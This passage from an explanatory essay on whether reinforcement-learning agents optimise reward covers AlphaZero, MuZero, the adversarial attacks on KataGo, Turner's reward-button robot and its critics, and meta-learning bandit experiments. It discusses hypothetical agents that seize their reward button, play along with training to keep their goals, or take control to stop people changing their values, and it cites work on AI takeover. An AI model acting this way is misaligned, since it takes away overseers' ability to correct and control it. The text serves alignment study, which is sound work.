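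AlphaZero's learning method works across these games, but each trained agent specialises in one. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### MuZero learns its own model

AlphaZero needs a simulator to compute the position after each move. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model to use in place of the simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third predicts good moves and the eventual return from any hidden state. MuZero then searches using only hidden states.

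Training only requires a hidden state to support accurate predictions of reward, return and the moves that the search will prefer. The state doesn't have to resemble a real board, and the model can ignore anything that makes no difference to these predictions, such as the scenery in a video game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, where earlier planning programs had done badly. More search helped much less in Atari than in Go, with little benefit beyond about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate there. The network also played Atari well with almost no search, which suggests that it had absorbed much of what the search had taught it. (A network can also learn to plan without any built-in search, as experiments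 with Sokoban suggest.)

### In what sense AlphaZero optimises reward

Unlike the one-weight bandit policy, AlphaZero optimises while it runs. It searches for the move with the best expected result, and in these games the result is the reward.

Suppose an engineer freezes a trained AlphaZero and then reverses the scoring, so that delivering checkmate counts as a loss. Unlike the frozen bandit policy, AlphaZero would partly adjust its play. Near the end of a game, its simulations would reach finished positions and score them by the new rule, so the search would avoid delivering checkmate. In the opening, few if any simulations get that far, so the program would still rely on a network trained under the old scoring. A frozen MuZero would not adjust even near the end, because its search uses predicted results throughout.

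Alex Turner has argued that AlphaZero does not optimise reward, because it relies on these learned estimates. Its network might have learned to value something that only accompanied winning in training, such as capturing pieces. His critics reply that the search corrects such mistakes, since looking far enough ahead reveals when a capture loses the game. This kind of search provably approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, and in that limit only the actual results of games determine its moves. AlphaZero's games give the critics some support, because it often sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage. But the proof applies to unlimited search, and a real program has to move after thousands or millions of simulations.

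Turner defines a reward optimiser by its choice between reward and the task. AlphaZero never faces that choice, because the only way to obtain +1 in its simulator is to win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) encodes a chess move as one of 4,672 possibilities, all of them ways of moving a piece. None of them edits the scoring program or threatens the operator, so the search cannot find a plan that does either, however deep it goes. Unlike Cohen's advanced agent, AlphaZero also has no need to investigate where its reward comes from.

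MuZero comes a little closer to that agent because it learns what brings reward. If an Atari game had a bug that awarded points for nothing, MuZero could learn to predict those points and plan to collect them. But the bug would be part of the game, and MuZero could exploit it only with the joystick. Even with a larger search or a better network, neither program could plan to act on the computer it runs on, because it would need a different set of actions and a model of what those actions do.

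### How complete the optimisation is

Superhuman play can be far from optimal, even inside the rules of a game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by AlphaZero's method. They trained an adversary only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo's weaknesses.

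The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple restriction on passing stopped the attack, so Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate sometimes falls sharply only one move before the capture.

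The second adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, enough for KataGo to play well above the best human level. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

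KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other was a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. Each defence failed against an adversary trained specifically to beat it:

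| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, trained on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and defending against an adversary that had stopped learning took fairly little compute. But new adversaries kept finding variations on the ring that a human player could easily counter.

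Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. When a program plays a copy of itself, both sides have the same blind spots, so neither exploits the other's mistakes. The average result is also even at any level of skill, so it is a poor measure of how close the program is to perfect play. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo became superhuman while still far from such a strategy.

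These results also limit what Turner's critics can claim. More search made KataGo harder to beat, as they would expect, but 10 million simulations per move did not make up for the network's error. In practice, AlphaZero-style programs optimise their networks' estimate of the chance of winning, which can be badly wrong in positions that self-play rarely produces.

### AlphaProof: from games to proofs

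DeepMind has since applied the same approach to mathematics with AlphaProof, which it described in *Nature* in 2025. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The statements still to be proved replace the board position, and proof steps replace moves. A network suggests steps, a tree search explores them, and the program receives a reward when Lean accepts the proof.

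Self-play can't supply the training problems here, so DeepMind used a language model to translate millions of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants and trains on them before it solves the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate program for geometry, it reached a silver-medal score, though the computation took days and human contestants have nine hours.

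AlphaProof has succeeded with AlphaZero's method in mathematics, a far broader subject than chess, but the two programs have the same advantages. A computer can carry out a chess move or a proof step in a fraction of a second, so millions of failed attempts are practical. The score is also exact, because the rules of chess determine who has won and Lean checks whether a proof is valid. However, Lean cannot check whether the problem was translated correctly, so a valid proof of the wrong statement would receive the full reward. For the Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand.

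MuZero can plan without a simulator, but it still needs a lot of easily collected experience to learn from. Even its more sample-efficient version used 200 million frames of each Atari game, equivalent to about 39 days of non-stop play. That much experience is easy to collect with an emulator but hard to collect with a robot. Running a company is harder to learn this way than an Atari game, because each trial can take months and people disagree about what counts as success.

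## A robot and its reward button: whether a trained policy pursues reward

AlphaZero can only get its reward by winning, so its games don't show what an agent would do if it could get the reward without doing the task. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner imagines a robot with this choice. A person trains the robot to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a button that delivers reward each time it succeeds. Later the robot learns what the button does. Cohen's argument suggests that a sufficiently advanced robot would seize the button, but Turner expects it to keep putting rubbish in the bin.

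He predicts that agents trained by deep RL (RL with neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also claims that reward is not a measure of how good an outcome is, although RL researchers often treat it as one.

### Why the robot might ignore the button

Turner's explanation starts with credit assignment, the part of training that identifies which of the agent's computations led to a reward and strengthens them. While the robot tidies up, its network processes images of the floor, the rubbish and the bin, so a press of the button strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the picture, grab it". After thousands of presses, the robot has many such rules, all about rubbish.

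Now the robot discovers how the button works. It can predict that pressing the button would change its network so that it pressed the button more often in future. This gives it no motive to press the button, since training has never strengthened a habit of choosing actions because they lead to reward. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people here because it suggests something pleasant. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead, and it is much less obvious that a robot would want a cognition-updater.

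Turner also describes how an agent could become a reward optimiser. Suppose you eat pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward signal in your brain. If you were thinking about your friends and the food, the signal strengthens those thoughts. But if you were thinking that pizza would activate your reward circuitry, it strengthens that thought instead, and you become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. On this account, what an agent comes to want depends heavily on what it was representing when the reward arrived.

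The robot might think about reward early in training, and the button presses would then strengthen those thoughts. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally think about making the walls blue, and nobody worries about that. The comparison is not quite fair, because an accurate prediction of reward can help the robot choose an action, while thinking about the walls cannot, since they stay blue whatever it does.

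Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. One critic objected that training also creates new computations. GPT-3, an early large language model, began as random numbers and came to represent the meanings of words. Turner accepted the general point and revised the essay in November 2022. He still expects new computations to concern whatever the agent is dealing with. A network that learns to escape from mazes has to tell exits from walls, but it gains nothing by representing the memory location where the training program stores the reward.

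Turner's second claim follows from the same account of training. Designers often speed up learning by giving a robot extra reward for an intermediate step, such as moving towards the rubbish. They use this practice, called reward shaping, to teach the robot, not because they think the step is valuable in itself. Turner therefore advises designers to ask what kind of agent a given schedule of rewards will produce, rather than look for a reward function that would be safe to maximise.

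### Convergence theorems and the untried button

For some RL algorithms, mathematicians have proved that the agent eventually reaches an optimal policy. If these theorems applied to the robot, and the button gave more reward than the rubbish, the robot would end up pressing the button.

Turner illustrates the theorems with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. In his example, a drug is extremely rewarding but available only on the other side of the world. The algorithm first raises the value of places near the drug, then of places near those, until the agent sets off across the world to take it, so an agent to which the theorems applied could not avoid addiction.

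But the guarantee depends on complete information. Value iteration needs a model of every state and action, and an algorithm that learns from experience, such as Q-learning, has to keep trying every action in every state. A real robot that did this would soon drive off a roof. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents "even a little—even in spirit".

What a policy learns can depend heavily on exploration, as a one-weight policy like the earlier bandit player shows. Suppose the robot can either bin rubbish, which earns a reward of 1, or press the button, which earns 10. At the start it presses the button only once in 100,000 steps on average. With REINFORCE and a step size of 1, binning rubbish lowers the weight for pressing by about 0.00001 each time, and each press raises it by about 10. The average update raises this weight, because REINFORCE follows the gradient of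 expected reward.

Training lasts 10,000 steps. In about 90% of training runs the robot never presses the button, and its chance of pressing it at each step drifts down from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 110,000. In the other 10%, the first press raises the chance to about 18%, and the robot will probably soon be pressing the button nearly all the time. The average update is therefore a poor predictor of what any particular robot will learn.

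These numbers support Turner's point about the theorems, but they also show how much damage one accidental press could do. He recommends keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can predict how a press would affect it, just as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. That works only if the designers know about every action that triggers unearned reward. RL researchers also choose algorithms partly by how much reward the resulting agents collect, so they tend to treat an agent's failure to find a source of reward as a fault and try to fix it.

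### Does training select for reward or for the task?

A common argument for expecting reward optimisers is that training selects policies that earn more reward, so the selected policies should be the ones that try to earn it.

Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward when it bins rubbish and at no other time, training selects just as strongly for binning rubbish. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training also selects for taking rubbish to red objects. A robot that wants reward, one that wants clean floors and one that likes red things would all earn the same return, so selecting for return does not favour any one of them.

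The reply is correct when reward and task coincide, but they rarely do. The person with the button will sometimes press it because the floor looks clean, although the rubbish is under the rug. A robot that predicts when the person will press can exploit these mistakes, unlike one that pursues only clean floors. Similarly, a language model trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the rater will like best. The critic who raised this objection regards the higher score as a strong initial reason to expect training to find the policy that pursues reward. Training can find it without lucky exploration, because the mistakes occur in ordinary training.

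Turner answered that a higher score may explain why training *should* produce such a policy, but not the steps by which it would. Others pointed out that factors besides the score also influence training. Regularisation, for example, penalises some kinds of network and could favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

The critic has the better of this exchange, I would say, only up to a point.

A robot that wanted the floor to *look* clean would also hide dirt under the rug, without caring about the button. So one kind of mistake in giving reward leads training to favour a slightly different goal, which need not be reward. Training would favour the pursuit of reward itself only if the mistakes were so varied that no simpler goal fitted them all.

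### The comparison with evolution

Turner offers evolution as a counterexample to the selection argument. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness for billions of years, yet it did not produce creatures whose goal is genetic fitness. People use contraception, and few try to have as many descendants as possible. So "we selected for X" does not imply "we got something that pursues X". Yudkowsky's argument about loss functions rests on the same comparison.

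The human counterexample refutes the general rule, but it is less useful for predicting what RL will produce. People do care about fitness to some extent. The critic who raised the problem of mistaken rewards noted that humans have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and expected further selection to strengthen it. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not simply attach a desire to it, whereas an agent that understood its own training could have a concept of reward. Cohen also objects that evolution has had too little time to adapt people to modern technology.

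Learning within a single lifetime may be a closer comparison, with the brain's reward signals as the button. Turner, who also makes this comparison, thinks that people learn to care about things like dogs through RL, and that they avoid stimulating their reward circuits directly because doing so would make them stop caring about dogs. The same critic doubts that human desires come from RL alone, since the fear of death, for instance, does not look like something a person learns from an internal reward signal. If evolution built in some of our desires more directly, our indifference to reward is weak evidence about an agent that has only RL.

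People do care somewhat about pleasure itself. Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza and feel no pleasure. He expects generally intelligent RL agents to care about reward too, but as a secondary value. A neuroscientist who studied dopamine went further, arguing that humans do optimise for reward, but badly, and that better reasoners would do so more consistently. However, many highly rational people make large sacrifices for things they care about more than their own pleasure. Some people would also refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that replaces real life with a more enjoyable simulation.

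### Would an agent protect its goals?

A robot that wants clean floors has a reason to avoid pressing its reward button. If it understands its own training, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing, and the floors would stay dirty. A person who has never taken heroin can refuse it for the same reason. Turner thinks this reasoning applies to most goals an agent might have, so a clever agent would avoid the experiences that could make it a reward optimiser.

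In another of Turner's examples, training has taught an agent to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1. The agent then comes to a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. Turner argues that the agent could stay out of the maze to avoid acquiring a taste for blueberries. A critic found this bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can surely also predict the reward, and would go and get it. The critic was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program descended from MuZero, would take the blueberry.

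He is probably right about EfficientZero, which plans using predicted reward and return. But an agent could predict reward accurately and still judge its plans by a learned value function that assigns raspberries a higher value. The example therefore shows that an agent could protect a goal other than reward, but not that training will produce such an agent.

Protecting a goal can also require earning reward. If an agent expects training to alter it whenever it scores badly, it might take the blueberry to score well and so keep its love of raspberries. One writer compares this to a person whom aliens are training to predict alien text, with brain surgery after every wrong answer. If the aliens leave the answers in view, the person will copy them to avoid surgery, without caring about the score for its own sake. Whether an agent protecting its goal seeks or avoids reward depends on how the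 training algorithm would change it in each case.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, noted that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent people from changing its values. He classed this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The distinction matters for understanding the robot, but people could lose control of the button in either case.

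### The restriction to model-free policy gradients

In September 2023, Turner added a note to the essay restricting it to model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE. The original text had said that the main lessons probably apply more widely, though the choice of algorithm might affect which values an agent develops. He had always made an exception for AIXI, which he agrees would seize its reward, but he denies that real systems approach AIXI as they improve. He suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation at run time is search.

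The neuroscientist pointed out that people plan important decisions using models of the world, and argued that any very capable agent will do the same. If so, the restricted claim does not cover the agents that people worry about most.

The name of a training algorithm is a poor guide to whether the trained policy plans. The algorithms that train language models are model-free by the usual definition, but a network that has learned from a vast amount of text may have an internal model of the consequences of its actions. The writer Gwern has also argued that a model-free algorithm can produce a network that does its own optimising.

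### Agents that know what reward is

So far, the robot has been trained for only one job. Suppose its designers also train it to solve mazes and write sonnets. A rule about grabbing rubbish helps only with its original job, so only rewards from that job strengthen the rule. A rule such as "work out what earns reward here and do that" could help with all three, so an agent with sufficiently broad training might learn that reward is what its successes have in common.

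Turner raised this possibility himself and answered that broad training selects equally strongly for an agent that simply does each rewarded activity. That is true of the training tasks, but the general rule of pursuing reward has an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where the agent has no ready-made habits. Cohen's example of the unfamiliar video games relies on this advantage, but one could object that a player can treat the score as evidence without wanting points from cheating.

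Language models create a more direct problem for Turner. He was sceptical in 2022 partly because he thought reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, before other goals had formed. But an agent at that stage would not know what reward was. People likewise come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

A language model, by contrast, can learn about reward before RL begins. Developers first pretrain it to predict enormous quantities of text, some of which discusses rewards and AI systems that pursue them. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed this case. In 2025 he withdrew the argument about timing, because a pretrained model can already have thoughts about reward when RL begins, and RL can strengthen them. The model is like the diner who already thinks of pizza as a way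 to activate his reward circuitry.

Turner has given two other reasons why he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining may teach a model the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may then act that way. He also thinks that developers who wanted a language model to prioritise reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

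### From a point of logic to a forecast

Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay on the forum LessWrong and praised it for correcting people who think that RL agents optimise reward by definition. He later retracted the review, partly because he felt unsure about the details of RL algorithms, and then reinstated it with a clarification. He still agreed that the claim is not true by definition, but he thought that various forms of reward-seeking were very likely.

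Those two opinions are compatible. The objections above don't refute the logical point, since none of them derives the robot's goals from the definition of RL. They rely on mistaken rewards, varied tasks or knowledge acquired in pretraining, each of which may or may not have the predicted effect. Turner's prediction that trained agents will not primarily value reward is also an empirical claim. Another commenter suggested weakening it from "won't" to "won't necessarily", which is about as much as the arguments support.

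Testing the prediction requires specifying what counts as pursuing reward. Järviniemi complained that "maximising reward" can mean several things. The robot might want the person's approval, a press of the button or a large number in the computer's memory, and it would behave differently in each case. If it wanted approval, for instance, it would have no reason to press the button itself.

In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra says her views would probably change a lot if experimenters made many successful predictions, in different domains, that a model would do something other than what its RL training seemed to encourage. For example, an experimenter could start with a pretrained model that can demonstrably recognise the colour red, and choose training that seems to encourage it to use this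 ability, such as rewarding it for approaching red objects. The experimenter would then predict that the model will do something else instead, such as approach purple objects, and check whether it does.

For the robot, the ability would be predicting when someone will press the button. Its training would have to include many cases where using that prediction earns more reward than tidying up. If Turner correctly predicted which robots would keep tidying anyway, his forecast would have much better support than the comparison with evolution gives it.

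## A recurrent network facing a changing bandit: how simple training can produce an optimiser

Turner limited his claim to model-free policy gradients, but Gwern argues that even these can train a network that does its own optimising. Gwern's example is a two-armed bandit whose arms swap payoffs.

He starts with a network that has no memory and behaves like the earlier one-weight policy. Once an engineer freezes its weights, it keeps pulling the old arm after a swap.

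Gwern then replaces it with a recurrent network. At each step, this network receives its previous action and reward and passes a set of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next step. The same algorithm trains it on a bandit whose arms swap from time to time, and the engineer again freezes the weights. After a swap, the network pulls the wrong arm a few times, gets no reward and changes to the other arm, although its weights stay the same.

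Unlike the one-weight policy, the recurrent network receives reward as an input, so its choices can depend on the rewards from its recent actions. Suppose the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A policy that always pulls the same arm averages 0.5 per pull in the long run, while one that always pulled whichever arm was currently better would average 0.8. Training therefore strengthens whatever makes the hidden state a useful record of past rewards.

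### The calculation behind the switch

Suppose an agent was sure the left arm was better, but now thinks there is a 2% chance that the arms have just swapped. Its odds that left is still better are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. It pulls left and gets nothing. Such a failure has a probability of 0.2 if left is still better and 0.8 if it is not, so by Bayes' rule each failure divides the odds by 4.

| Failures in a row | Odds that left is better | Expected payout, left | Expected payout, right |
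|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 12.25 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.06 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.77 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

After the third failure, the right arm has the higher expected payout, and the agent switches. A success on the left would have multiplied the odds by 4, cancelling one failure. If the agent also allows for further swaps between pulls, the odds fall to about 0.6 to 1 after three failures, and it still switches.

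An agent that chooses this way maximises expected reward as it runs. REINFORCE contains neither Bayes' rule nor a model of the swaps, but it can adjust a network flexible enough to represent both, and it favours changes that increase reward. A simple training algorithm can therefore produce a policy that adapts to obtain reward. Gwern points out that evolution produced people who can plan, although it cannot plan either.

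### Inference or a tally of failures?

The odds in this example depend only on the number of failures minus the number of successes. A fixed rule that adds one for each failure, subtracts one for each success and switches when the total reaches three would make the same choices without representing any probabilities. Gwern suggests that a one-line rule of this kind could replace the trained network and use a tiny fraction of the computation.

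Changing the bandit might show which method the network uses, whereas watching it play the same bandit for longer would not. If the arms paid with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each failure would divide the odds by 9, and two failures would be enough to justify switching. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would take ten. A network that inferred the payouts from experience and changed the number of failures it waited for accordingly could not be using a fixed threshold of three. Researchers could also examine the network's hidden state, or train a network with an extra input that sometimes reveals the better arm and see whether it switches before any failures.

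None of these tests would rule out a more elaborate fixed rule. But a Bayesian agent in the simple bandit needs to remember only the tally, so a rule that uses the tally is one way of carrying out the inference, though it is correct for only one pair of payouts and one rate of swapping. The range of conditions the network can handle is what matters in practice.

### Experiments with bandits

DeepMind researchers had trained networks like the one in Gwern's example years before he used it. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) calls the method deep meta-reinforcement learning. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusts a recurrent network's weights over many related tasks, and the network comes to learn quickly within each task by changing its hidden state.

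In the basic experiment, the network got a new pair of arms in each episode, with payout probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and 100 pulls. It had 48 memory units and received its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull as inputs. The researchers trained it for 20,000 episodes with a model-free policy-gradient algorithm, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new episodes.

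The frozen network lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal Bayesian method for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

Another experiment came close to Gwern's changing bandit. The payout probabilities drifted during each episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the network had only its own rewards to indicate which kind it was in. The network did better than a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. When Wang and colleagues fitted that rule to the network's choices, they found that the network responded more strongly to recent rewards in the fast-changing episodes, which a tally with a fixed threshold would not do.

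The network could also give up immediate reward for information. In one task with eleven arms and five pulls, one arm gave a reward of 5 and nine others gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward revealed which arm gave 5. Pulling the informative arm first and then the best arm four times yields 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one yields 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm first. This resembles AIXI's reason for trying an unfamiliar arm, but the informative arm was the same in every episode, so the network could have learned to pull that arm first and then the arm its reward indicated, without comparing any plans.

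Wang and colleagues looked for planning more directly with a task from neuroscience. The agent chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own place but occasionally to the other's, and one place gives a reward much more often. If a choice leads to a reward by the unlikely route, an agent acting on simple habit would repeat it, whereas a planner would switch to the other option, which leads to the same place more often. The network behaved like a planner. But a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation in the right way, and Wang and colleagues suspect that theirs did.

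### Comparing a trained network with a Bayesian

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, looked inside networks of this kind. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks simple enough to calculate the optimal strategy. On a bandit with two independent arms, for instance, an optimal agent needs to track only how often each arm has produced a reward and how often it has not.

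The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. To compare their internal calculations, the researchers fed both agents the same history and trained another network to translate the internal state of one into that of the other. They then checked whether an agent still produced the right outputs when it started from the translated state. Translating the recurrent networks' states into the optimal agents' states worked well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because the recurrent networks also kept unnecessary information, such as the order in which successes and failures had occurred.

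An accurate translation of states is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks did well on this measure in the bandit tasks. This is apparently because a large recurrent network ends up in a distinct state after almost any history. The matching outputs are better evidence that training taught the networks to *use* the relevant information. Researchers have tried the method only on tasks where they already know the optimal answer, and Mikulik and colleagues warn that training on harder tasks may not reach the optimum.

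### When training produces a habit instead

A recurrent network that sees its rewards will not necessarily learn from them. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied a bandit with one arm that always gives a reward of 0 and another whose average reward varies between episodes and is usually negative. Trying the uncertain arm is worthwhile only if its average reward is positive often enough and the agent can tell when it is positive in time to benefit. Otherwise the best policy is to choose the safe arm every time.

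Lange and Sprekeler's trained networks largely followed this calculation. Some learned to explore, and others ignored the uncertain arm even when it was better. Near the boundary between the two conditions, where exploring was slightly better in theory, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Some explored and some never tried the uncertain arm, so the same training can produce a network that learns or one that follows a fixed habit.

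Episode length had a similar effect in a small maze. Networks trained on short episodes walked straight to a small reward that was always in the same place, while those trained on longer episodes learned to search for larger rewards whose positions changed. But a network trained on one episode length did worse when it had more or less time, which suggests that it had learned a strategy suited to its training conditions rather than a general method of maximising reward.

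### The adaptive agent

DeepMind later applied meta-reinforcement learning to a far larger set of tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. AdA sees the world in the first person and has to achieve a goal, such as placing two objects together. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects meet, and the agent often has to discover them by experiment. For example, two objects might vanish and leave a third.

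Each task lasted between 10 and 40 seconds, and during training AdA had up to six attempts at it. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory. The main single-player version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

AdA's score improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, with no change to its weights. It typically tried different combinations of objects until it found a solution, then carried it out more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved over successive attempts about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training.

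The researchers also changed parts of the training to see which mattered:

- **Memory.** An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets a network look up stored information from earlier steps directly, restored most of the performance, and a transformer (a network built around attention) did best.
- **Choice of tasks.** Selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent worked much better than choosing them at random.
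- **Variety.** Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks outperformed those trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks.
- **A teacher.** A large network trained from scratch did worse than a much smaller one. It overtook the smaller network if it first spent four billion steps learning partly from a small trained agent.
- **Number of attempts.** Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13. Training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory produced agents that kept improving for more than 30 minutes.

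AdA shows that learned adaptation can extend well beyond bandits, but it is a less clear counterexample to Turner than Gwern's network is. Bauer and colleagues describe its training algorithm as model-based, because the agent learns to predict rewards and its own future actions a few steps ahead. AdA also receives both a description of the goal and its previous reward. It might use the reward to check whether it has reached the goal, or use the goal to predict reward, and the comparisons above do not distinguish between these possibilities.

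### Do language models learn from rewards in a prompt?

Language models can also change their behaviour without changing their weights, by using their context (the text they are currently processing). A developer can put a model's earlier attempts at a task into its context, each with a score, and ask it to try again. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, but they disagree about whether the scores have much effect.

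*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary language models are already reinforcement learners in this sense. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model had 50 attempts at each problem. Another copy of the same model scored the steps, and the instructions alternated between trying something new and building on the best attempts so far. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when it made 50 independent attempts. Performance fell when the researchers set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context.

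Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, used a stricter control. They gave models the same attempts with true scores, random scores, no scores, or scores reversed so that the worst attempts looked best. On programming problems and in a simulated science laboratory, seeing past attempts helped, but the scores made little difference. Even with reversed scores, the model they tested over repeated attempts did better than with no past attempts.

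They then held the past attempts constant and tested six models on 60 programming problems, giving 360 combinations. In only 14 combinations did true scores produce better results than random scores, reversed scores and no past attempts. In another 133, the model improved but did not need the true scores. In the other 213, the model did not improve.

The models often copied what they saw, including failures. One model reproduced its lowest-scoring attempt 0.7% of the time with no examples, and 3.1% of the time when it was shown that attempt among others, without scores. Adding the true scores reduced this only to 2.5%. The scores had the effect expected from RL, but it was much smaller than the effect of seeing the attempt.

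Song and colleagues set all the scores to zero, which also marks every attempt as a failure, so their comparison does not easily isolate the value of accurate scores. Reversing the scores is a better test. Song and colleagues do have other evidence. They had a model try to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training ended, which it could not have memorised, and scored each attempt for overlap with the real text. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent sampling soon levelled off. Both groups could be right about their own tasks, since Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, none trained specifically to learn from rewards in context.

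Language models can now be trained this way. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a method that rewards an agent for its results over several attempts and has it write reflections on earlier ones. With its weights frozen, the agent outperformed agents trained with ordinary RL by 11% on the puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to settings with several agents, and reports that its agents adapt to new opponents. Reversing the rewards in these agents' contexts would show how much they rely on reward rather than on other feedback.

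### Following a signal and controlling it

If an engineer tampered with the input of Gwern's frozen network so that it was 1 after every pull of the right arm and 0 after every pull of the left, the network would settle on the right arm, even if only the left arm actually gave a reward. It chooses arms by the number it receives, as an agent with Cohen's camera model would. This makes it closer to pursuing reward than a robot with a fixed habit of picking up rubbish.

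But the network doesn't need to represent where the number comes from, and neither of its actions lets it protect the input from the engineer. If pulling one arm happened to fix the input at 1 permanently, the network would stay with that arm after trying it, as it would with any arm that always gave a reward. For this network, as for AlphaZero, getting reward never conflicts with doing the task.

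Training on varied tasks, with memory and enough time to use it, favours a policy that finds out what earns reward in the current task and then does it. (A simulated training run over many environments addresses how far greater variety increases reward-seeking.) To control the source of its reward, a policy would also need to know something about that source and have actions that could affect it. Training could teach it to use these if doing so regularly increased reward, just as it taught Wang's network to start with the informative arm. Without such experience, the policy would have to work out for itself that controlling the source would be useful, which following a reward signal within a task does not require.

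## CoinRun and Sokoban: looking for goals and plans in trained networks

The recurrent network in the bandit experiments receives its last reward as an input, so it can change its behaviour when the payouts change. Many game-playing networks receive only observations of the game, and have to rely on whatever goals they learned in training. Researchers have examined what these goals are by inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour in altered CoinRun levels, and by looking for plans inside a network trained to play Sokoban.

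### The agent that runs past the coin

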